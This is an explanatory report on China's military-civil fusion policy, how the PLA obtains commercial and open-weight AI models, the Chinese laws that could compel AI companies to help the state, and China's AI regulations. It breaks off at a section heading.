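# China's military-civil fusion and the credibility of Chinese restraint on frontier AI

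## The party-state, its army and the policy of military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion (军民融合) is the Chinese policy of joining civilian and military research, industry and procurement so that each strengthens the other. Chinese leaders have used the name since 2007, and Xi Jinping, who has led the Chinese Communist Party since 2012, made the policy a national strategy. It covers ports, satellites, university laboratories and artificial intelligence (AI). The same leadership also regulates the companies that build China's AI, deciding what their products may do and which may be released to the public.

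The party-state, meaning the Party together with the government, courts and army that it directs, therefore both regulates AI and gains power from it. In September 2026 China's defence minister, Dong Jun, opened a military forum in Beijing by urging other countries to write shared rules for the technology. His own armed forces give AI a high priority, according to The Straits Times' *China defence minister urges nations to step up AI oversight*. If Beijing went further and promised to hold back from building, releasing or using some powerful AI system, other governments would first need to understand who gives orders to whom in the party-state before they could judge whether to believe the promise.

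### Who commands the regulators and the army

In China the Party stands above the state. Its Central Committee has about two hundred full members and rarely meets. Between meetings, the Politburo and its seven-man Standing Committee make the decisions, and Xi heads both as general secretary. Premier Li Qiang runs the State Council, the government's cabinet, which carries out the Party's decisions.

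The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces as a whole, answers directly to the Party. It takes its orders from the Central Military Commission, which Xi also chairs. In an August 2017 speech, reprinted in English as *Build Our Military into a World-Class Force* (Xi, 2025), he put obedience first among the army's duties, saying it must be a force that "obeys the Party's command". The government's current five-year plan, available in English as EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, repeats the principle of the Party's "absolute leadership" over the armed forces and places ultimate responsibility with the commission's chairman. The Ministry of National Defense, under the State Council, handles the army's diplomacy and does not command troops.

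Three civilian bodies matter most for AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of internet services and generative AI services, which produce text, images or sound on request. It is a government agency in title, but it is also the staff office of the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. The other two bodies, the ministries in the table below, deal more with industry and research than with content.

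| Body | Its part in AI | Who stands above it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Regulates internet and generative AI services | The Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission (chair: Xi) |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Promotes and supervises the software, telecoms and electronics industries | State Council (premier: Li Qiang), then the Politburo Standing Committee (head: Xi) |
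| Ministry of Science and Technology | Plans and funds research | State Council, and the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission |
| People's Liberation Army | Buys and uses AI | Central Military Commission (chair: Xi) |

CAC officials and military officers cannot give each other orders, because their lines of command meet only among the Party's top leaders. Since 2017 those leaders have had a body for dealings between the two sides, the Central Commission for Integrated Military and Civilian Development (the fusion commission). Marine Corps University (2025) counts 26 senior members, drawn from the Standing Committee, the State Council and the Central Military Commission. Xi chaired its first meeting, and the then premier, Li Keqiang, was one of three vice-chairmen from the Standing Committee, according to *Central Commission for Integrated Military and Civilian Development*, a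 note from CCAS, an Indian research centre. Xi therefore heads the Party, the army and the commission that links the army to the economy. *Xi stresses integrated military, civilian development* (People's Daily, 2017) lists all three posts.

Below that level, civilian and military bodies have plenty of contact but no shared command. For instance, the agency that oversees the defence industry is part of the industry ministry, which also handles civilian software. But if the CAC wanted to keep a model out of use and a PLA command wanted it, only people on Party bodies that Xi chairs could settle the dispute. No court or parliament outside the Party could overrule them.

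### What the policy consists of

Chinese leaders use the term "military-civil fusion" for both an industrial practice and the wider national strategy it belongs to, so the narrow and broad definitions of it are both accurate. China Daily (2015), a state newspaper, used the narrow one, describing "a closer partnership between the defense industry and civilian enterprises" in which the two share technologies, equipment, staff and facilities to meet military and commercial needs. The Pentagon uses the broad one. According to a summary by HSToday, an American security news site, the Pentagon says China fuses its economic and social strategies with its security strategies to build a single national system.

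Military-civil fusion is supposed to move technology in both directions. Chinese planners speak of "spin-off", in which military inventions find civilian uses, and "spin-on", in which civilian inventions go to the army (Tang, 2026, *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*). Spin-on matters more for AI because commercial companies build the leading models.

The policy's tools are fairly ordinary individually. Reformers of military procurement have tried to lower the barriers that keep civilian firms from bidding, with mixed success according to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025). Registered military suppliers gain some prestige and can receive government subsidies. A National Military-Civilian Fusion Industry Investment Fund buys shares in companies, including at least 18 listed ones (The Wire China, 2024). National laboratories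 combine civilian and military priorities in fields such as quantum information and AI. The "Seven Sons of National Defence", universities with close ties to the defence sector, do research for the PLA and win its contracts. Local governments have competed to host "innovation demonstration zones" where officials could test new ways of integrating the civilian and military sectors. Planners also want major infrastructure to meet defence requirements from the start, and military and civilian technical standards to be compatible.

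Military-civil fusion is distinct from state ownership, since a private start-up may sell software to the army and a state-owned company may never sell it anything. In their work on PLA suppliers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, McFaul and colleagues separate state-owned enterprises from research institutions and from "nontraditional vendors", companies that do not report state ownership. Xi's reforms were meant to bring more of the civilian sector into a market that state conglomerates had long dominated. The investment fund blurs the distinction, because it can give the state a stake in a company without making the company a state enterprise.

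A sale to the army also does not prove that the policy is at work. All armies buy from private companies, and the Pentagon buys a great deal from Silicon Valley. Through fusion, the party-state tries to change who may bid for contracts, whose standards apply, which research the state funds and what it can mobilise in a war. Outsiders find it hard to tell ordinary purchases from those that result from the policy. McFaul and colleagues went through two years of the PLA's published contract awards for AI and still wrote that it was unclear whether the policy was responsible for the pattern they had found. Some of those companies might have sold to the army anyway.

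The last related term is dual-use technology, which means technology with both civilian and military uses. The term describes the technology rather than government policy, since the same vision software can sort parcels and identify tanks under any policy. By 2018 Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district, had produced many dual-use goods, including 3D-printed parts for rockets and satellites, but its application to become a military-civil fusion demonstration zone failed. In the Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Seeks to Reinvigorate Military-Civilian Integration* (2023), the political scientist Arthur Ding and his co-author Tristan Tang suggest that it failed because the district had grown rich on civilian business, and its officials and entrepreneurs would have resisted a change that threatened their revenue. No official has confirmed this inference, but if it is right, it is evidence against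 the view that the party-state can simply direct its technology companies to serve the army.

### From Deng to Xi

China's arms industry under Mao followed the Soviet model. State factories built weapons to orders from above and had little contact with the rest of the economy. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping, who led the country after Mao, introduced "civil-military integration" (军民结合), which mainly used the arms industry to help the civilian economy. Deng encouraged arms makers to produce civilian and dual-use goods, both to make them more efficient and to increase the supply of consumer goods.

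In the 1990s integration slowly took root as a way of modernising the army, according to a study from the US National Defense University's NDU Press (2019). From 2005 the government gradually opened the defence market to private firms. Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, introduced the present term in 2007, replacing a verb for combining two things with one for melting them together. English readers can easily miss the change, because official translators continued to translate both terms as "civil-military integration". In 2000 a defence white paper already contained a slogan about uniting the needs of peace and war, but neither Jiang Zemin nor Hu put much of the nation's resources behind it, according to Jamestown Foundation's *White Paper Expounds Civil-Military Relations in Xi Era*.

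Sources disagree about when Xi Jinping raised military-civil fusion to a national strategy. China Daily traces the label to a Party meeting in 2013, while Jamestown Foundation's *Civil-Military Fusion and the PLA's Pursuit of Dominance in Emerging Technologies* gives 2014. NDU Press says Xi announced the step in March 2015 and the Politburo ratified it a year later. The official record fits the last version best. On 12 March 2015, Xi told the army's delegates to parliament to carry out "the development strategy of civil-military integration", according to a report by the state news agency Xinhua published in China Daily as *Xi calls for closer civil-military integration to boost army combativeness* (2015). In a June 2017 speech, published in English as China Daily's *Deeper Civil-Military Integration* (2021), he described the policy as already "upgraded as a national strategy".

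That June speech came at the first session of the fusion commission, which adopted its working rules and a work plan (Zhao, 2017, *Call to merge civil and military work*). Xi named the areas where he saw the most room for progress, including infrastructure, the defence industry, weapons procurement, talent training and mobilisation for war (CGTN, 2017, *China names key areas of military-civilian integration*). In September the commission adopted a plan for the defence industry. In October Xi included the policy in his report to the 19th Party Congress, the five-yearly meeting at which the Party sets its course.

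Then the momentum weakened. More than twenty local governments reportedly applied to become demonstration zones, but Ding and Tang found only one that had reportedly been approved, Guzhenkou, a naval port area in Shandong province with a young defence industry and few vested interests. In March 2019 the army's own newspaper warned that participation by civilian firms was slow and in places stalling. Six years later officials were still working on the procedures for qualifying companies to supply the army.

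### A phrase goes out of use

Xi brought up fusion every March from 2013 to 2018 when he spoke to the army's delegation in parliament, but never did so in those speeches from 2019 to 2022. Ding and Tang, who made the comparison for the Jamestown Foundation, mention that the omission led to speculation that Xi had lost interest.

Tai Ming Cheung, who directs the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, has a different explanation. The authorities at first promoted the policy through documents, trade fairs and open research. The publicity alarmed Washington, which came to believe that any Chinese company or laboratory might pass foreign technology to the army. According to Cheung's *National Strategic Integration* (2023), the Chinese authorities then censored the term in 2019. Companies seem to have become wary of the name too. The 18 listed firms that had taken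 money from the fusion investment fund all obscured its name in recent shareholder reports, either deleting the characters for "military-civil fusion" or replacing them with asterisks. McFaul and colleagues are more cautious and call the reasons for the decline unclear. Trouble at home and criticism abroad could both have contributed. But the firms' behaviour fits Cheung's explanation better, because a company has more reason to hide the policy's name if it might drive away foreign customers or suppliers than if the policy has merely stalled.

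Officials now use the phrase "integrated national strategies and strategic capabilities" (一体化国家战略体系和能力) in place of the old one. It means that economic, scientific and defence planners should draw up their strategies together and pool their resources for a single national purpose. Cheung counted its uses in five major state and military outlets and found fewer than 20 a year on average from 2017 to 2021, but 127 in the first nine months of 2023, after Xi had taken it up again in a speech to the army.

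Xi first used the newer phrase at the fusion commission's June 2017 session. In *一体化的国家战略体系和能力构成与构建研究*, Huang and Ma (2019), who both worked at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, record that Xi's first version described a "military-civil integrated" system, and that the drafters had shortened this to "integrated" by the Party Congress four months later. Huang and Ma treat the integrated system as the goal of fusion. So did Xi, who told the army's delegates in 2018 that carrying out fusion was a "prerequisite" for building it. Kania (2023) also described it as the policy's objective in testimony to a US congressional commission.

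Cheung goes further and treats the new phrase as the name of a successor policy, "bigger, bolder, and broader" than a fusion programme that Beijing had shelved. This is partly convincing, because the new formula covers reserves, mobilisation and national planning at the highest level, but the claim that the old policy was shelved is doubtful. Cheung cites a scholar at the PLA's National Defense University who says the fusion commission is in charge of the new system. A list of China's national strategies that the Jamestown Foundation (2025) published in September still includes the Military-Civil Fusion Development Strategy.

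The best evidence that military-civil fusion continues under a new name is the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, which parliament adopted in March 2026. Cheung had expected few if any official documents on the subject. Chapter 56 of the plan has the new phrase as its title and, in EUCLERA's translation, never mentions military-civil fusion, but it contains the old policy's joint planning, shared resources, common standards and reform of equipment purchasing. In a sentence that bears directly on AI, the government undertakes to "improve the channel for military adoption of frontier science and technology achievements" from the civilian side. Tang, who calls the chapter the plan's section on military-civil fusion, reads this as a promise of "green channels", or fast lanes for selected civilian technologies. He adds that an army with a working ordinary route for such technology would not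 need them.

So the policy has outlived its name, with wider aims and a patchy record of carrying them out. Outsiders can learn little about Chinese intentions from how often officials mention a policy. Officials began to talk less about fusion while keeping its aims, and in the years when they had talked about it often, they announced a good deal that never happened.

### Frontier AI and the companies that build it

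Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software or, with the right tools, carry out long tasks on a computer. A model stores what it learns in its parameters, or "weights", a long list of numbers that training adjusts. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of money, far more than running a finished one.

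Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, so that they can monitor how customers use the model and cut off those they distrust. Others publish the weights, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and alter it. The developer of such an open-weight model cannot see what users do with it or take it back.

The best-known Chinese developers are Alibaba, the online retailer, which makes Qwen; DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund; Zhipu, which came out of Tsinghua University; Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi; and MiniMax. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu also build large models. All began as commercial companies, and none is a state conglomerate of the kind that has traditionally armed the PLA. The first five have published the weights of leading models, and Beijing promotes open weights abroad as a way for other countries to get cheaper, if slightly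 less advanced, models.

The state supports the AI industry. According to a New York Times report published in Greek by Enikos as *Το σχέδιο του για να κατακτήσει το μέλλον της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης*, economists estimate that state-guided funds put more than $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023. The report also describes a technology park outside Beijing that Xi visited in February. Hundreds of companies there work on chips and AI models, and the city gives them free computing power worth tens of millions of dollars. The park's exhibition hall displays chips for nuclear missiles alongside brain implants that might help paralysed patients speak.

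Open weights change the role of military-civil fusion, because the army can obtain a published model without the developer's consent, a subsidy scheme or a seat on a commission. A PLA unit can download Qwen like anyone else, and then needs only the machines to run it. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), a machine-edited version of an agency story published by ChinaTechNews, reports that in November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives cited Chinese procurement records in which the military sought servers able to run DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system.

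## What AI companies supply to the Chinese military, and whether they can refuse

The PLA can download published models for free, but it also buys software, hardware and engineers' time, and many of those purchases leave a public record. Its units post notices on an online procurement platform, first to ask for bids and then to name the winner. These notices are the best evidence outsiders have of what the PLA gets from commercial AI companies. They omit secret work, and they can be misleading because a unit may ask for one company's model by name and buy it from another.

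### Who wins the contracts

McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 AI-related award notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They searched for Chinese keywords and had a language model judge whether each purchase concerned AI. A person settled disagreements between the two methods. Their broad definition covers anything that may involve AI-enabled systems, the hardware for them or data handling, except medical equipment, so the collection includes drones and virtual-reality trainers as well as language models.

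The notices list 1,560 winners. The team analyzed the 338 that won at least two contracts, counting a subsidiary's contracts as its parent's, and grouped them by what they disclose about their ownership. The 243 nontraditional vendors among them won 764 contracts in total, more than either of the other two groups.

| Group | Suppliers with two or more contracts | Total disclosed value | Average disclosed contract |
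|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

State-owned enterprises won contracts more than four times as large on average as those of commercial firms, and they received about 63 percent of the disclosed money that went to all these suppliers. China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned maker of military radars and command systems, won 90 contracts. The PLA does draw on commercial firms, but counting contracts exaggerates how much it depends on them. The averages leave out contracts with no published price, which are about a fifth of those that companies won and more than a third of those that research institutions won.

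These sums are small compared with China's military spending, which is estimated at several hundred billion dollars a year. The 2,090 notices that give a price total $535.5 million over two years. But the market is growing. The PLA published 1,039 AI-related awards from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of 20 percent (McFaul and colleagues report 16 percent, which does not match their own counts). The disclosed value rose by 12.5 percent.

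The nontraditional vendors are mostly small specialists, and two-thirds were founded after 2010. iFlytek Digital won the most contracts, 20, including one for a system to process and translate speech and another for decision-support software. A company's declared ownership may reveal little. iFlytek Digital belonged to iFlytek, a large speech-recognition company, until 2021, when iFlytek reportedly sold its shares to a group whose ultimate beneficiaries were iFlytek executives. Another vendor, Sichuan Tengden, was founded by a former state aircraft designer, and its investors include two provincial-level governments. It sold the PLA Rocket Force the TB-001, a combat drone that the force has flown around Japan and Taiwan. This is one of the first known cases of a firm outside the state sector supplying the PLA with a complete military system.

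The vendors that McFaul and colleagues describe do not include any frontier developers, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba or Zhipu. The data show the PLA buying AI from many commercial firms but provide little evidence about the companies that build the strongest models.

The totals are almost certainly too low because they leave out secret contracts. The commercial firms' share could be too low or too high. State conglomerates may do more of the secret work, but a firm that carries out a public contract well can also win later ones by invitation, out of public view. McFaul and colleagues doubt whether the fusion policy produced the pattern, and the vendors' founding dates add to that doubt because the whole Chinese technology industry was growing fast in those years.

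### What the army asks for

An award notice gives little beyond a project title, a winner and usually a price. The PLA's requests for proposal, which invite bids, are much more detailed. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) covers more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years. It focuses on command, intelligence, cyber operations and targeting, and leaves most requests about robots, chips and satellites for later work.

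Several of the requests involve language models. One buyer wanted "large foundation models" that could work together on video, images, speech and text from news and government sources. Another wanted a language model to gather "cognitive domain information" from across the internet and analyse the targets of influence operations. (PLA writers use "cognitive domain" for the beliefs and emotions that shape people's decisions.) A request for a system to create deepfakes (fabricated video and audio of real people) specified source material in at least ten languages. Many other requests were for older kinds of AI, for instance to recognise submarines by sound or to combine data from several sensors and track ships.

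Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA is strongly interested in software that helps commanders make decisions, partly, they argue, because it doesn't trust its own officers' judgement. If they are right, the PLA has a reason to want better models that doesn't depend on the fusion policy.

The requests are evidence of what units wanted. Most had small budgets, and many gave the supplier only three to six months, which suggests trials and prototypes. Probasco and colleagues found no major weapons systems among them and could not tell which projects produced anything that worked or that a unit later used. Other researchers will struggle to check the selection because the documents are no longer online and Probasco and colleagues withheld references to them, though they offered to answer questions directly.

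Some of the requests were for DeepSeek's models. Many of the notices required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, and DeepSeek was founded in 2023. Such a rule could keep a young developer from bidding, but an older company could still supply the developer's model.

### Four routes from a developer to the army

A commercial model can reach a PLA unit by four routes, and the developer's involvement ranges from selling to the army to not knowing that the army has the model. One route is through an integrator, a company that combines other firms' hardware and software into a working system.

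| Route | What the developer does | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with the developer | Sells the model to the army or adapts it | An award notice with the developer's name, unless the work is secret |
| Purchase through an integrator | Possibly nothing, since another company installs the model | An award notice with the integrator's name |
| Free download | Publishes the weights for everyone | Usually nothing, sometimes a research paper |
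| Compelled help | Hands over data, access or unpublished weights on demand | Almost nothing |

The best public evidence about how a single model reaches the Chinese military points to integrators, the companies that build it into products. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, the PLA explicitly requested tools based on DeepSeek's models in dozens of procurement documents from a six-month period in 2025. The count is approximate, and the procurement platform carries about 25,000 notices a day. Private companies won most of the contracts. One of the biggest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a computer maker that mainly uses Huawei processors and AI chips and may work on classified projects. Its defence contracts, worth tens of millions of renminbi, are all for hardware. In such deals, the army pays for machines that can run DeepSeek's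 models, and DeepSeek may have contributed only a model it had already released for free.

Some defence engineers say they already use DeepSeek. In 2025 a senior figure at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, part of the state-owned aircraft maker AVIC, said his team was working with it. He had helped develop the PLA's J-15 and J-35 fighters. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology like the model because it can run on modest Chinese chips, which would suit a drone that has lost contact with its headquarters. According to one paper, it used about 40 percent less energy in training than GPT-4-class systems (GPT-4 is an OpenAI model from 2023). Such figures come from people recommending the model to the army and need outside testing.

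Other military researchers are less enthusiastic. Experts at the army's artillery and air defence academy wrote that DeepSeek's R1 model was too large for small autonomous platforms, and that its V3 model sometimes gave risky advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Evaluators at defence institutes complained of unpredictable delays and of tests too small to support firm conclusions. The Jamestown Foundation says adoption is still at an early stage. Police forces are also trying out DeepSeek, mostly to draft documents and do other basic work.

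Military researchers have also drawn on American models without the developers' agreement. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), a Reuters story from August 2026 carried by AsiaOne, reported on more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents, over 60 of which a Jamestown researcher had analysed. It described how researchers with military links used "distillation", which means training a small model on the answers of a stronger one. This costs far less than building a strong model from scratch. Researchers in PLA Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks.

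Other researchers had used Anthropic's Claude model to produce training data. Anthropic replied that it does not offer commercial access to Claude in China. Beijing rejects the wider American complaint about distillation and argues that US firms do the same. Hardly anyone would infer from this case that OpenAI supplies the PLA. Similarly, a PLA paper or notice that mentions DeepSeek does not by itself show that DeepSeek is a supplier, although DeepSeek, unlike OpenAI, answers to the same party-state as the army.

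### A model on a closed network

In November 2026, a joint report by the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China cited PLA procurement records, including notices in which the PLA requested specific AI models. In one, it specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a practice network on which units rehearse attack and defence. In another, it named four families of models for an isolated network.

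The report comes from the two chairmen, Republicans Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar. They used it to call for a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and high-risk infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Their seven-month investigation was mainly about American companies that build on Chinese models. The procurement notices are stronger evidence than the chairmen's general claims about Chinese companies, because the PLA wrote the notices and had no reason to invent a demand. But a notice about an isolated network does not show that the developers took part.

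Suppose a PLA unit wants a DeepSeek model to search and summarise secret documents on a network with no internet connection. It publishes a request, and an integrator wins the contract. The integrator's engineers download the model's weights, which anyone can download, and carry them on a disk to the unit's building, where they load the model onto the unit's own servers. Then they connect it to the document store, set up passwords and perhaps train it further on the unit's papers. After that, the soldiers' questions and the model's answers stay inside the building.

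DeepSeek has received no payment or request, and it may never learn that the system exists. It released R1 under the standard MIT licence, which allows any use, including military use, so the integrator did not need to ask permission. An army with secrets to protect has good reason to prefer a copy it runs itself to a model that runs on the developer's servers, as researchers at Unit 96941 recognised.

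The House chairmen raise the same difficulty about American use of Chinese models. They worry that a company can download a model once, alter it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. Airbnb told the committees that it uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and Anysphere built the main model of its coding tool, Cursor, on one from Moonshot. Open weights are as available to Californian companies as to the PLA, which limits the advantage the PLA gets from them.

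According to the chairmen's foreword, an American developer reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits (working attacks on software flaws) about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, that American model had been considered too dangerous for general release. Because the Zhipu model's weights are open, a PLA cyber unit could download it the day it came out.

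DeepSeek may still have been involved in military work. Its engineers could have helped an integrator make the model run well on Huawei chips, or prepared a private version for the army under a secret contract. A notice that names the model is evidence only that the army thinks it useful. Evidence of a supply relationship would be payments to the developer, its staff on a military site, or a version of the model that never appeared in public.

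### What Washington alleges about Zhipu and Alibaba

American officials and legislators go further in two cases. In an annex to the House report, the committees say with only "moderate confidence" that the PLA's Cyberspace Force, the branch responsible for operations in computer networks, has visited Zhipu. In American intelligence practice, that phrase means the information is plausible and credibly sourced but lacks enough corroboration for a firmer judgement. Zhipu is already on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts the American technology that a company can obtain. Visits would show contact between the company and the military, and probably had some purpose, but they would not show that Zhipu had sold or given the military anything.

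The allegations about Alibaba are more serious and even harder for outsiders to check. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House national security memo that included declassified "top secret" intelligence. According to Asia Times's summary of the story, the memo alleged that Alibaba gave the PLA technical support for operations against targets in the United States, as well as access to customers' internet addresses, payment records and Wi-Fi information. It also alleged that Alibaba employees had passed on AI services and knowledge of "zero-day" flaws, which are software weaknesses that the maker has not yet fixed. Alibaba denied all the allegations and called the story a malicious public relations effort to undermine the recent improvement in trade relations.

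The memo, if accurate, would be evidence that a developer knowingly helped the army, which the procurement notices do not show. But the public has only a newspaper's description of the memo, which itself relies on secret sources. Washington was also in a trade dispute with Beijing at the time and had reasons to want its allies to distrust Chinese cloud companies. The claims may still be true. The alleged conduct would leave no public trace, so the company's denial is as hard to check as the accusation.

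The Pentagon has since stated its view more formally through the 1260H list, which names companies it regards as supporting the Chinese military. It added Tencent in January 2025, and in October the deputy defense secretary reportedly told Congress that Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD belonged there too. In a December 2025 letter, the House Select Committee on China (2025) welcomed both steps and asked for more companies to be added. In 2026, a few weeks after Donald Trump met Xi in Beijing, the Pentagon put Alibaba, Baidu and BYD on the list, which named 188 companies.

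Alibaba rejected the designation and said it operates independently of the Chinese military. The Chinese embassy in Washington accused the United States of misusing national security to justify discriminatory trade measures. Companies on the list lose access to US defence contracts and research money, but listing has no immediate effect on their ordinary business. The listing adds little evidence, because it records the US government's judgement without showing the public the sales or services behind it. The committee's letter describes the firms it wants listed as "military-civil fusion contributors", a term that could cover much more than selling software to the military.

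### Whether a company could refuse

Once a developer has published a model, it cannot stop the army from downloading it, and it could enforce a ban on military use only by suing the army in courts that answer to the Party. A company's refusal can matter only for what it still controls: its customers' data, unpublished models, computing power and engineers' time. Three Chinese laws apply to these.

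The most direct legal obligation comes from the National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies, which under Article 5 include the military's own, to request that help. Anyone who obstructs their lawful work risks a warning or up to fifteen days' detention, and prosecution if the conduct is criminal. A company can report officials who abuse their powers, but the law gives it no procedure for contesting a request in court.

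Chinese defenders of the National Intelligence Law fairly point out that it includes the words "in accordance with the law" and that another article tells the agencies to respect the rights of individuals and organisations. These would be real limits if an independent court applied them. A more useful limit for a company is that the law is about intelligence work. An agency could use it to demand Alibaba's customer records, but it would be a strange basis for ordering DeepSeek to write fire-control software for an artillery brigade.

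The National Defense Law, revised in 2020, is broader and vaguer. It requires citizens and organisations to support national defence and to assist the armed forces with training, combat readiness and operations. Its rules on military purchasing are narrower. Companies that take on defence research or accept military orders must deliver goods and services of the required standard, but the law does not plainly oblige companies to bid for such work.

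A company would have the least room to refuse under the National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010. When the country's sovereignty, unity, territory or security is under threat, the standing committee of parliament can order full or partial mobilisation. Local governments may then requisition civilian resources that the army needs, and every organisation must comply, though it can claim compensation. The law defines these resources as facilities, equipment, premises and other goods, which clearly covers data centres but may not cover model weights. A company would be unwise to rely on that distinction in a war over Taiwan.

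The same law lets the authorities compel and fine an enterprise that refuses or deliberately delays an order for military goods. The law covers both peacetime preparation and mobilisation itself, so lawyers could dispute whether the penalty applies in peacetime.

Legally, a Chinese AI company can stay out of ordinary peacetime military procurement by not bidding. But officials can pressure it without invoking any law. The CAC decides which generative AI services may open to the public, state-guided funds hold shares in AI companies, and local governments provide subsidies and free computing power. A founder who depended on all of these would think hard before refusing a military request.

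No Chinese AI company is publicly known to have refused a request from the PLA, and there is no public case of the authorities punishing one for refusing. The closest thing to a refusal is Zhongguancun's apparent reluctance to become a military-civil fusion zone, which had more to do with money than with moral objections. In the United States, by contrast, Anthropic's refusal to remove restrictions on military uses of its models became public within months, and the government declared the company a supply-chain risk.

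Fear may explain the lack of Chinese cases, but another possible explanation is that the army has plenty of willing suppliers. McFaul and colleagues counted 3,789 organisations among the bidders for AI contracts, and the true number is probably higher because each notice names at most three bidders. With so many firms competing for modest contracts, an officer turned down by one company could go to another, or download a language model if he needed one. Officials would need to compel a company only if it had something the army couldn't get elsewhere, and if they did so under the intelligence law, the company would have to keep it secret.

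The legal power to compel companies is not evidence that officials have used it on an AI company, though American politicians often speak as if it settled the matter. Moolenaar said that Chinese AI companies "could turn over data" from Airbnb and Anysphere if Beijing asked, according to Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*. Rush Doshi of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, warned in a congressional hearing that Chinese law could force firms to cooperate with state intelligence, according to *US warns of China AI, robot threat*. Both are right about the text of the law. The memo about Alibaba does allege an actual transfer of data, but it has not shown in public whether the company was compelled or cooperated willingly.

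For now the PLA seldom needs to ask the leading Chinese developers for their models, because they publish so much of what they make. That may change. The House chairmen's foreword mentions new licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If developers stopped publishing their best weights, the PLA could no longer download them or get them through an integrator working without the developer. It would have to contract with the developer or compel it, and a company's ability to refuse would matter far more than it does today.

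## What Chinese AI rules cover, whom they leave out and who writes them

China's regulators wrote their AI rules for services that reach the public. Most other uses of AI fall outside them, including those in banks, laboratories and the military. A company must satisfy the CAC before it opens a chatbot to the Chinese public, but a PLA unit can load the same model onto its own servers without contacting the CAC.

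China has no general AI law. The legislature has passed broad laws on networks and data, and the CAC and other agencies have issued narrower regulations for particular kinds of AI product. Even the legislature's first clause on AI came amid a pivot towards "a more sector-specific regulatory approach", according to Caixin Global's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025). National standards supply the technical detail, such as how many questions a developer must put to a model before launch.

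### The rules in force

| Rules | In force since | Who must act | What they must do, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm recommendation provisions | March 2022 | Online services whose algorithms could sway public opinion | File the algorithm with the CAC within ten working days of starting the service |
| Deep-synthesis provisions | January 2023 | Services that generate or alter text, images, sound or video, and the companies that supply their technology | File the algorithm, label content that could mislead people, and assess security before launching new products that could sway opinion |
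| Interim measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Anyone offering generative AI to the public in mainland China | Assess security and file with the CAC, in practice before launch |
| Labelling measures | September 2025 | Generative AI services and the platforms that carry their output | Mark AI-made content, both visibly and inside the file, when they produce or distribute it |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | Everyone who runs a network | Protect the network at all times and keep its logs for at least six months |
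| Measures on human-like AI services | July 2026 | Services that imitate a person and engage users emotionally | In the published draft, tell users they are talking to a machine, and assess security before launch and again as the audience grows |

A service must file if it has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". This phrase, which recurs across the regulations, covers services through which many people could spread views or organise. Han Kun (2023), a Chinese law firm, lists the kinds of algorithm that the 2022 provisions cover, including those that generate content, push it to individual users, rank it, filter searches or allocate work, as when an app assigns deliveries to drivers. The deep-synthesis provisions extended the duty to file to companies that only supply technology, so a developer that sells its model to an app maker must file even if it has no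 users of its own.

The labelling measures cover both the services that generate AI content and the platforms that distribute it. A service that generates an image must add a visible mark and a hidden one in the file's data. Social platforms must check for the hidden mark and warn users if they find it. Users can ask the service for a copy without the visible mark, but they must accept responsibility for it, and the service must keep a record.

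The Cybersecurity Law ranks above all these regulations, but its new AI clause adds the least. The legislature amended the law through 14 articles, effective 1 January 2026, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research, building computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms and strengthening risk monitoring, but it places no duty on any company. The higher fines matter more to companies. The heaviest reach 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million), and regulators can also close a website or revoke a licence, according to CSET's English text, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026).

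The newest regulation deals with companion chatbots. The CAC published a draft in December 2025, which the state news site Huanqiu reproduced, and invited comments until late January. The draft covered products that simulate human personality, thinking and communication to interact emotionally with people. Providers would have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and have a person take over when a user talked of suicide. They would also need a new security assessment when a service reached a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The rules address addiction and distress, and a more capable model would not trigger them unless it also interacted emotionally with people and had an audience.

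### One chatbot on its way to the public

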